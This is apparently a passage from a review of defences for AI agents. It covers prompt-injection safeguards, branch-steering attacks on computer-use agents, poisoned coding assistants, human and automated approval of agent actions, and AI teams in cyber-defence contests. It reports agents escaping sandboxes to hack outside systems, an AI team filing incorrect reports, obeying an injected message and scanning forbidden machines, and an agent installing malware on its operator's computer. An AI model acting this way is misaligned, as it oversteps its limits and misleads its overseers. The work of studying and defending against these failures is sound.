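An agent that has to plan before it reads a to-do list can't carry out a request to do everything on it, because the request doesn't say what the tasks are. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers most often use to test these defences, require the agent to change its plan as it learns more.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require this. Each also includes a genuine third-party instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a checkout page telling it to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four main models. No attack succeeded either, but an agent that did nothing would have got the same results. With GPT-4o, an undefended agent completed 53% of the tasks. Two more flexible systems, DRIFT and Progent, completed 30% and 7%.

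Every task in this benchmark is difficult for a system like CaMeL, so its score of zero is not a fair estimate of how it would perform in an ordinary office. But users often delegate in this way, and doing so is a large part of an agent's appeal.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted data from the planner in variables, but the planner can open a variable if it needs to. Everything the planner then decides counts as untrusted, and security policies can block it from taking important actions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks on average than a simple planner under the same policies when using GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. When the researchers turned the policies off, attacks succeeded, so hiding the data was not enough by itself.

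Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison exaggerates the cost of enforced limits. Researchers typically compare a defended agent that can't ask for help with an undefended agent that may do anything. In practice, many companies make undefended agents ask a person before each important action. Kolluri and colleagues instead measure

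TCR@k = share of tasks completed with at most k human approvals

On AgentDojo, simple information-flow control cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when planning. It cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks when neither agent could ask for help. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once and the agent can then do all ten.

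This is a good reply if the alternative is constant approval requests, which people soon stop reading, but it is less convincing for someone who would otherwise let the agent work alone. The measure also assumes that people would approve every request on the tasks the agent completes. Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without attacks. A user who vouches for a malicious email gives the attacker all ten actions at once.

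### Permitted actions that are still wrong

A plan written in advance may include a step that helps the attacker. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. Their planner has to prepare for many possible screens, so plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. At best, the agent kept 57% of the performance of leading models without these restrictions.

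Many of the plans included a step for closing a cookie notice if one appeared. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The model reading the screen reported the fake notice's position, and the agent clicked it and opened the attacker's website. Control-flow integrity didn't help, because clicking on cookie notices was in the plan. The researchers call this attack *branch steering*. Checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model helped only partly, and the researchers designed attacks against both.

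CaMeL's data policies are also hard to apply here. It's easy to write a policy for a command to send an email, but a click at certain coordinates could do almost anything. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes listing the sites and tools the agent may use in each branch, and asking the user for any critical value that no authorised source can supply. A fake cookie notice could still trick the agent into clicking, but it shouldn't be able to take the agent to an unlisted site. The user would have to answer more questions, and the agent would be less able to use unlisted sites.

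### Who writes the policy?

Ma and colleagues did not test CaMeL on Li and colleagues' 60 tasks because each group of tasks would have needed its own extensive policies. An app developer can write permissions for an app that does one job, but an agent's job changes with every request. Users also express limits in words like "sensitive" or "harmful", which a reference monitor can't apply until someone defines them.

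A language model could write a policy for each request, but Christodorescu and colleagues warn that nobody could guarantee that the policy matched what the user meant. They also reject using a model as the reference monitor, because an attacker could fool it too. They propose translating requests into formal rules and checking the translation, but they accept that any automatic check of ordinary language will sometimes be wrong. Their approach would still be an improvement if the system wrote the rules before the agent read any untrusted material, because the attacker wouldn't have chosen any mistakes in the rules.

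A more worrying objection is that very capable agents will find ways around any limits. During internal tests at OpenAI with some of the models' own safeguards turned off, agents in separate sandboxes found that they could all reach a service for downloading software packages. With no outside attacker directing them, they used it to communicate with one another and get onto the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

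Christodorescu and colleagues reply that the sandboxes were badly designed. The package service could make internet requests for the agents without a proper check, which violated complete mediation, and it had more access than it needed. This seems right about the incident but a little too convenient as a general defence. After any escape, someone can identify a missing check, so no failure would ever count against the principles. The principles should be judged by whether engineers can find the gaps before the agents do, which Christodorescu and colleagues agree is difficult when the system relies on large, general-purpose services. Their better argument is that people can read and analyse explicit rules, and can tighten one without accidentally allowing something the old rule blocked, an assurance that retraining a model doesn't offer.

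### The case for hardening models as well

With enforced limits, an attack must fool the model and also produce a harmful action that the limits allow. If attacks mislead the model 2% of the time and the limits allow a harmful action in a tenth of those cases, 0.2% of attacks do harm. But attackers will look for harm that the limits allow, such as a false summary or a click on a fake notice. The limits stop very little of this, so almost all the protection has to come from the model.

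Some experiments favour hardened models. *INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent on agents that run commands. Neither improved security measurably, and with Progent, agents completed 64% to 75% fewer tasks on three of four models. Only a model trained to resist injection was measurably more secure. The researchers had not reproduced CaMeL in full, and they caution against applying the result to other versions.

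In Li and colleagues' tests, the hardened model Meta SecAlign completed 55% of the tasks and attacks succeeded 9% of the time, which they considered the most practical balance among the defences tested. But they used one fixed attack, and Meta SecAlign had performed poorly against the adaptive search in *The Attacker Moves Second*. CaMeL protects best against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which a fixed test can't measure.

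It is hard to decide whether CaMeL's protection justifies the tasks lost by using it. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' security tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL could only reduce the number of tasks it completed. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might still succeed. For an agent that makes payments from a company's account, losing a tenth of its tasks is probably acceptable in exchange for limits that hold when the model fails. Someone who wants help planning a holiday may prefer a hardened model and a rule that it can't spend money.

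## People approving the actions of coding and web agents

Limits enforced outside the model often rely on a person to approve an action. Many coding agents, for example, ask before they run a command or change a file, which makes the person the last check. In experiments, people have approved between a third and nearly nine tenths of the requests they should have refused. The range is probably wide partly because bad requests appeared more often in some experiments than in others.

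### Insecure code from a poisoned assistant

Early research tested how people review code rather than actions. An attacker can *poison* a coding assistant by corrupting its training data so that it suggests insecure code for certain tasks. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 30 professional developers would notice the insecure code. The developers came from three companies and had an average of ten years' programming experience, and 12 worked in security. Ten used a poisoned assistant that wrote code from a description, ten used a poisoned tool that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers did not tell the developers about the poisoning.

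Each developer wrote three short programs to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up a website's internet address. The table shows the share of developers whose code had each weakness and, in brackets, the share who had accepted that weakness from the poisoned tool.

| Weakness | Assistant that wrote code | Tool that completed lines | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
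| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query that lets users inject commands | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Address lookup that lets users inject commands | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The assistant that wrote code was associated with much worse encryption and address lookups. The database task is different, because nine of the ten developers without an AI tool made the same mistake. The study had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so it can't separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of copying code from any assistant. Developers can also write insecure code with an unpoisoned assistant. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked with and without GitHub Copilot, and none produced a fully secure program either way.

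Security specialists did no better overall. None of the eight who had an AI tool used a secure encryption key, and most of the specialists said they had focused on making the program work in the time available. The tool that completed lines did less damage mainly because developers first searched the web for examples and had often found secure code before the tool suggested anything.

The assistant in that study was far weaker than current ones, but a newer experiment had a similar result. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tampered with ChatGPT's settings or with the browser, then had 21 people write code with ChatGPT. Seven of the eight participants in one version of the experiment and ten of the 13 in the other did not notice the vulnerabilities. Most participants were graduate students with security training. Participants who had more often considered that an assistant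 might do harm missed fewer vulnerabilities (r = −0.44, p = 0.04), but this was one of several correlations tested on a small group.

### Overseeing a web agent

A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a data-sharing box that is already ticked. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's web agent. In the overseen tasks, they watched a recording of Operator at work, which they could pause, allow to continue or skip.

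Participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent, averaged over the 16 designs. The paper says that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so most of the differences on individual tasks mean little.

Much of the improvement may be due to the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On the 11 it avoided, participants succeeded 90% of the time alone and 98% when overseeing it. Participants found the five it asked about harder, succeeding 33% of the time alone and 54% when overseeing it.

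Oversight did help with some of these. Participants avoided the pre-ticked box 80% of the time when overseeing the agent, compared with 33% when doing the task alone. They often did so by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This counted as avoiding the manipulation, but the user would still have to do the task.

Participants also paid less attention to the rest of the page. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed the alternatives. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. Because they were watching a recording, they could not take over and correct a mistake. With a real agent they might have done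 so, but they might also have done something else instead of watching.

### A game with frequent threats

In a browser game by the developer Alex Wauters, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed one threat in three. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

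Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands and 35% of attempts to read data the agent should not access, such as stored passwords. They did especially badly when the command did not show what it would run. They approved three such commands 52.5% of the time, even though the game displayed the missing information just above the prompt. Players also rejected harmless commands, with 45% refusing a routine deletion of files that the software could easily recreate.

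One developer collected these data informally, from players who chose to take part and had only their score at stake. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew to expect them. The comparisons between types of command are therefore more useful than the overall miss rate. Players missed more threats towards the end of a game, possibly because they were tired, but they were also running out of time.

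### Why rare threats matter

In ordinary work, nearly every request is harmless. Suppose that one in 1,000 is bad, and that a reviewer catches two thirds of the bad requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones. For every 1,000 requests, the reviewer blocks about 50 good ones and, on average, 0.67 bad ones, which is about 75 good requests blocked for each bad one caught. In general,

good requests blocked per bad one caught = (1 − r) × f / (r × c)

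where r is the share of requests that are bad, f is the share of good requests that the reviewer wrongly blocks, and c is the share of bad requests that the reviewer catches. If r rises to 34%, as in the game, the same reviewer blocks only 0.15 good requests for each bad one caught. Nearly nine in ten of their refusals are then correct, compared with about one in 76 in ordinary work.

Blocking 75 good requests may be reasonable if it saves a company's main database. But at ten seconds per request, careful review takes more than four hours for each bad request caught. Reviewers also learn that alarming requests are nearly always harmless, so they are likely to become less careful.

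You can't tell from the ratio alone that this has happened. Suppose the reviewer now wrongly blocks only 1% of good requests and catches 13.6% of bad ones. They still block about 73 good requests for each bad one caught, but the share of bad requests getting through has risen from 33% to 86%.

### What users of coding agents approve

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this decline may be due to differences between testers, because those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

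The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. They were also working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. They did far worse than the game's players, who caught two thirds of threats. The rarity of threats probably explains part of the gap, but the commands and the people also differed.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through without thinking. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. These percentages are weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were bad. The experiment is much better evidence. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude presents is also suggestive, although people reject plans for many reasons besides safety.

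Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't necessarily check its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, such as by deleting data or exposing a password.

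Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports and can't establish why awareness and approval without close review go together.

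Many people avoid the prompts altogether. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. These reports show that both problems occur outside experiments, but not how often each practice leads to harm.

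### Fewer prompts

Anthropic responded by replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, which it calls auto mode. In August 2026, it became the default for Claude Code on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced it would extend this to most Claude apps. A model checks all actions that could do serious damage and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the user's request. The agent then looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

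Anthropic doesn't let this model see the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read, so they can't persuade the model to approve an action. A fast first check wrongly flags 8.5% of good actions. A slower second check reconsiders the flagged actions and reduces this to 0.4%, but the two checks together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. If one action in 1,000 is bad, the checks would block about five good actions for each bad one they catch, compared with 75 for the human reviewer in the earlier example.

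In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused six of the 116 it allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the total only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too. As with radiologists and diagnostic models, multiplying the two error rates would make the combination look safer than it was.

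Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many ordinary commands the testers or auto mode wrongly blocked in this experiment. It also compared auto mode with people who were hardly checking. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. Attackers might also get around the model. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, designed attacks on auto mode, and 12% succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the model, 7% did.

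A filter like this could also make the remaining prompts more worth reading. At the rates above, about one in six blocked actions would be bad, so a person who reviewed only those would find threats in a far larger share of prompts than someone who reviewed every action.

However, people who see bad requests more often may still approve them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the user. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information,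 deleting things and reading private data.

| | Asked about everything | Model reviewed first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In the second group, seven of every ten prompts were about actions nobody had requested, and people approved 46% of those actions. People who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. Setting the rules may have made them feel already protected, but the study can't confirm this.

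Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have considered helpful. Yan also assigned some of the third group separately, after the initial random assignment. The results are therefore evidence that fewer prompts don't automatically improve people's decisions, but weaker evidence that rules make those decisions worse.

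### Clearer prompts

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that developers must assess what an operation will do and whether it fits the task they delegated. A good approval prompt has to help with both judgements, because the command alone often shows neither. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected a list of the agent's code changes were less likely to approve some of the riskiest actions without close review, perhaps because the list gave them something concrete to check.

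Better presentation of an agent's work can save people time without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each on how users check a web agent's work. They designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy was about the same. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but the increase in misplaced confidence is worrying for displays meant as a safeguard.

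### Automatic limits

A prompt can also let the user set a limit. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, which offers choices such as allowing an agent to search one folder but not the whole computer. It enforces the choice and prompts the user again if the agent tries to go further. In a study with 16 people, lasting permissions made up 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Lasting permissions from ordinary prompts gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool, whereas those from ConLeash all had limits. ConLeash's permissions allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions to go ahead without another prompt.

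This approach doesn't depend on people reading every prompt, which helps because only three of the 16 said they normally read them carefully. But a careless user can still set too wide a limit. The software also has to interpret the user's wishes correctly. It correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote in ordinary language. The other three were too vague, such as one about not touching "my photos".

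Automatic reviewers and limits catch different problems. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, while an earlier version of auto mode flagged only six. The test used ConLeash's own definition of overstepping, and many of these actions may have been harmless. Auto mode looks mainly for actions that are dangerous in themselves, so it let an agent delete a folder in another project.

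The strictest limits block an action without asking the user. In Yan's study, the few "never" rules that people set blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, whereas "ask" rules stopped only a third of theirs. Anthropic has added a similar rule to auto mode against sending code or passwords to outsiders. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, which is much harder to do by accident than clicking "approve" after many earlier prompts.

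## Contests between attackers and defenders on live networks

Besides refusing dangerous commands, network defenders have to keep email and websites running, answer requests from colleagues, and deal with intruders who adapt to each countermeasure. In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC), the leading American student contest in network defence, *blue teams* defend simulated company networks against a *red team* of professional attackers. In the April 2026 final, a blue team made up entirely of AI agents came seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

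### How the contest scores a defence

NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025) award points for keeping required services running and for completing business tasks that arrive throughout the event. Teams lose points for long outages, for asking the organisers to restore a system, and for each successful intrusion. A thorough report on an intrusion can reduce the penalty for it.

The national rules don't give weights, but NECCDL, the contest's north-eastern league, publishes its own. They amount to

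score = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × B − R

where S is the share of service points the team earns, B is its share of the business-task points, and R is the penalty for intrusions, which can't exceed 0.5. Suppose one team earns 90% of the service points and 50% of the task points, another does the reverse, and intrusions cost each of them 0.2. Both score 0.5. A team could keep most intruders out by disconnecting its machines, but it would give up the service points and might incur a further penalty for the outage.

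A team's final place is a rough guide to how well it resisted the attackers. In *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, a blog post by a member of the red team, qweary (2026) describes how the attackers set off malware they had planted on every network. Services failed across almost the whole scoreboard. Only one team stayed up, because it had found and removed the malware in time, but it finished sixth.

### An AI team against AI-assisted attackers

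Anthropic entered the AI team, which had up to 32 agents and worked with little help from the company's staff. Each student team had eight members. The rules restrict entry to full-time students and give exhibition teams no official placing, and Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) counts only ten teams. The AI team's score would therefore probably have put it seventh. It beat four student teams that had qualified through regional contests.

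The final ran for 16 hours over two days. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) describes one of the hardest periods for the university's team, which came sixth. The attackers took down the login systems, and the students had to rebuild them from scratch while business requests kept coming in.

The red team used AI too. David Cowen and Evan Anderson, who attacked the AI team, had Anthropic's Claude Code plan and carry out attacks, and sometimes left it running while they went for food. During one lunch break, an agent broke into a machine by itself and shared its access with the other agents. Cowen and Anderson kept their agents on narrow tasks. They had reason to be careful, because an agent working for another attacker, Dan Borges, installed malware on Borges's own computer to learn what the malware did.

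According to qweary, each blue team in the final faced its own group of two to four attackers. The AI team's place therefore depended partly on how good Cowen and Anderson were and on how well Claude both attacked and defended. With a different pair, the team might have finished several places higher or lower.

### What the agents did and what they reported

*Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026), by the same red-team member, gives the fullest account of such a team at work. It covers the western regional final a month earlier, where another of Anthropic's AI teams came fifth of nine. He says the team's strength was its output, and he believes it answered more business tasks than all the student teams combined. But the volunteers who played the company's staff and customers judged over half of the answers nonsensical, hallucinatory or incomplete. Presumably some of these described work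 that the agents had not done. The team also did worse than most student teams at keeping services running and avoiding penalties for intrusions.

Some of its security reports were unreliable too. The agents printed a letter to the red team claiming to have found the server that controlled the attackers' malware. According to qweary, the agents had the wrong address. They had correctly found a hidden account, but he had put it there as a decoy, hoping that its removal would make the defenders feel safe. Outside a contest, a manager who reads a mistaken report that the agents have dealt with an intrusion may stop looking for it.

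The red team wrote back to hint that some of the AI team's own services and files were compromised. Soon afterwards the agents began shutting down their own services, and took a long time to recover. The message looks like a successful prompt injection, but it may not have been the only cause, because the attackers had just knocked out the team's router. A worried student might also have believed the hint. The agents later scanned the attackers' machines, which the rules forbid, and the organisers had to intervene.

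This account comes from one participant, who wrote the AI attack tool he was using, so it calls for some caution. Also, few teams in the contest were purely human. Anthropic had given each student team $100 of access to Claude. One of the company's research fellows told Cal Poly Pomona that they were comparing people, people with AI, and the model by itself.

### Tenth of 28, with gentler attackers

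Anthropic had entered Claude in the same series of contests a year earlier. The table combines Anthropic's account of those entries with the 2026 results.

| Contest | AI team's place | Student teams it beat | How its situation differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | 18 of 27 | The red team attacked it less aggressively |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | 3 of 8 | It had no physical devices, such as cameras, to defend |
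| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | 4 of 8 | It had no camera, thermal printer or industrial control panel |
| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | 4 of 10 | It had up to 32 agents, and its attackers relied heavily on AI |

The qualifier looks like Claude's best performance, but it is the hardest to interpret because the attacks were lighter. Under the north-eastern weights, a team that earns 60% of both kinds of points scores 0.35 if it loses 0.25 to intrusions, and 0.55 if it loses 0.05. Lighter attacks also knock out fewer services, so the real advantage could be larger. Anthropic calls the qualifier a preliminary experiment and mentions the lighter attacks, but quoting only "tenth of 28" omits this main reason for doubt.

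Claude was also handicapped in the qualifier by an outdated tool for running commands, which its operators had given it by accident. In the regional it had a better tool, and different agents specialised in jobs such as securing machines and responding to incidents. It kept its services running through the attacks better than some human teams did.

Two stranger failures would probably not have appeared in a short test. One server played an animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. The text pictures of fish filled the model's working memory, the system summarised them for a fresh copy of Claude, and the fresh copy had no record that Claude had been trying to log in. In a qualifying round, after many hours of summarising its own progress, Claude drifted into vaguely philosophical reflections and stopped working.

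The two regional placings, sixth of nine and then fifth of nine, are also poor evidence of how much the AI team improved in a year, because by 2026 the students and the attackers were using AI as well. If everyone's tools improve equally, the AI team's placing stays the same even if the team has become much better.

### Puzzles that don't fight back

Most hacking contests use fixed puzzles. In *capture the flag*, competitors break into a prepared program or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves they have solved the puzzle. Anthropic entered Claude in contests in 2025, and its results depended heavily on how hard the puzzles were. Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in a contest aimed at secondary-school students, but solved no puzzles in two of the hardest contests. In another contest, for technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and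 only two more in the next two days.

Such puzzles quickly stop distinguishing between strong teams. At the BSidesSF conference in 2025, only the winning team came close to solving every puzzle. In 2026, 16 teams solved them all and the top ten had fully automated the process, although the puzzles were not much easier, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026).

Failed attempts at a puzzle usually waste only time, and one success is enough, as it was for showing a car a fake stop sign. An agent with a 10% chance on each of 16 independent attempts solves the puzzle 81% of the time. Defending a network has to work continuously, like hiding a real stop sign. An agent with a 95% chance of avoiding a serious failure in each hour of a 16-hour contest gets through the whole contest without one only 44% of the time. In a live contest that 95% can also change, because attackers look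 for whatever the defender handles badly and return to it.

### What counts as a successful defence?

Anthropic concluded from its 2025 entries that AI would make defenders' work harder, at least in the near term, because it speeds up simple attacks and an attacker needs to succeed only once. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI is better at attacking than defending. They had AI agents attack and defend the same targets at the same time, under the same time pressure, and required the defenders to keep services available. They found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. This counts against a large advantage for attackers under these rules, but it doesn't show that the two sides were equal, since a modest difference can easily go undetected.

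The comparison also depends on what the defender has to achieve. Three possible standards, from loosest to strictest, are

P(flaw fixed) ≥ P(flaw fixed and service running) ≥ P(flaw fixed, service running and no intrusion)

How well defenders do against attackers depends on what counts as a successful defence. Suppose that in 100 matches the attacking agents get into 30 targets and the defending agents fix the flaw in 60. If fixing the flaw is enough, the defenders succeed twice as often as the attackers. But half of the fixes break the service, so if the service must also keep working, the defenders succeed 30 times, as often as the attackers. In half of those 30 matches the attacker gets in anyway, perhaps before the repair or by another route. If the defenders must also keep the attacker out, they succeed only 15 times, half as often as the attackers.

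In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found and repaired flaws in large bodies of software, but had no live intruder to keep out. DARPA reports that teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. These results are impressive for software repair, but they provide little evidence of how the same systems would perform while someone was using one of the flaws against them.

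The strictest standard has the opposite problem, because almost nobody meets it. In the 2026 national final, qweary's group took control of its student opponents' network within 15 minutes. By that standard the students had already failed, but they rebuilt their systems, locked experienced attackers out of parts of the network and finished sixth. Most organisations will suffer a break-in sooner or later, so limiting the damage is at least as important for them as preventing every intrusion. The NCCDC's scoring reflects this better than a pass-or-fail test would.

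### AI defenders in simulated networks

A *cyber range* is a simulated network for training and testing. Ranges are more realistic than puzzles, but in many of them nobody defends the machines. Even hard ranges may not stay hard for long. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest range the UK AI Security Institute had built.

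In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) propose adding AI defenders that secure the machines, watch for intruders and respond to them. They ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without a defender.

| Simulated network | Attacker alone | Against an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small test network, 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Larger test network, 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
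| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines | No machines |
| Business exercise | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 machines |

The last figure is inferred from a reported drop of 45%. For the two test networks, the table shows the most effective of three arrangements: one defending agent at a point the attacker had to pass, an agent on every machine, or one agent with full control of the network. In the business exercise, the defender also slowed the attacker by a factor of three.

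These are large effects, but the experiment measured success by the flags and machines the attacker captured. A defender could do very well on both measures by making the machines unusable for everyone. The defending agents also had administrator access from the start. This is realistic, but it means the results don't show whether the model is better at defending than at attacking.

The researchers have a commercial interest in their conclusions that ranges need AI defenders and that a small Alias model, alias2-mini, can be a competent one. They work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI security tools, and for CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks. Outsiders can't easily check the military and business results, because those scenarios are not public.

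The paper's summary reports that alias2-mini detected the attacker in the business exercise ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did. But the small model failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Alias2-mini matched Opus 4.6 on the two test networks and in the military exercise, though the researchers attribute the military result to protections that were already in place. The model seems able to follow a routine for securing machines but bad at handling an intruder.

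Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect ranges with AI defenders to remain difficult, because better models will improve both sides. This is plausible, but the two sides may not improve at the same rate. If attackers improve faster, these ranges will also become too easy, though later.

### Game theory as a guide for agents

A defender who can't watch everything has to choose where to look. *Cut-the-Rope*, an older game-theoretic model, treats an attack as a route through a network of steps towards some valuable target. The defender inspects one point at a time without knowing where the attacker is. The chance of catching the attacker is

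P(caught) = Σ σ(c) × P(c)

where σ(c) is the probability that the defender inspects point c, P(c) is the probability that the attacker is there at that moment, and the sum covers every point that the defender could inspect. The defender chooses the inspection probabilities that give the best result against the attacker's best choice of route.

For example, suppose there are two routes with one checkpoint each. An inspection catches an attacker on route A 60% of the time, and one on route B 30% of the time. It is tempting to inspect A more often because inspections work better there, but then the attacker would take B. The defender should inspect A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, so that the chance of catching the attacker is 20% on either route:

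1/3 × 0.6 = 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2

If the defender divided inspections evenly, the attacker would take route B and the chance would be 15%. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own plan.

Experts normally draw the map of possible attacks by hand. In *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), a language model draws it from the records of an AI agent's work, software calculates the equilibrium, and the agent receives a short summary of the result. The maps had 6 to 15 points, 70% to 90% of which matched those in experts' maps. The method replaces the probability of success at each step with an estimate of effort, based partly on how much text and money the agent used. A step that takes one agent little effort may take a human intruder much more, so the map may not give defenders a general picture of the risks.

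In 44 runs against one known flaw, adding the summary raised the attacking agent's success rate from 20.0% to 42.9%. The introduction mentions a 3.21-fold improvement, which doesn't fit these figures. If the researchers divided the runs evenly between the two versions, the gain was about five successes, which could plausibly be due to chance.

The researchers also tested teams that attacked and defended at once. A team whose attacking and defending agents shared one map won 52.4% of its matches against an unguided team and lost 28.6%. These percentages would fit 11 wins and six losses in 21 matches. If there were 21 matches, two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this wide about a third of the time. In another exercise, the team with the shared map beat one whose attackers and defenders had separate maps by 55% to 15%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting defenders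 see what their own attackers have learned, which doesn't require game theory. Most of these researchers also work for Alias Robotics, and the method extends the company's software.

### People and AI on the same side

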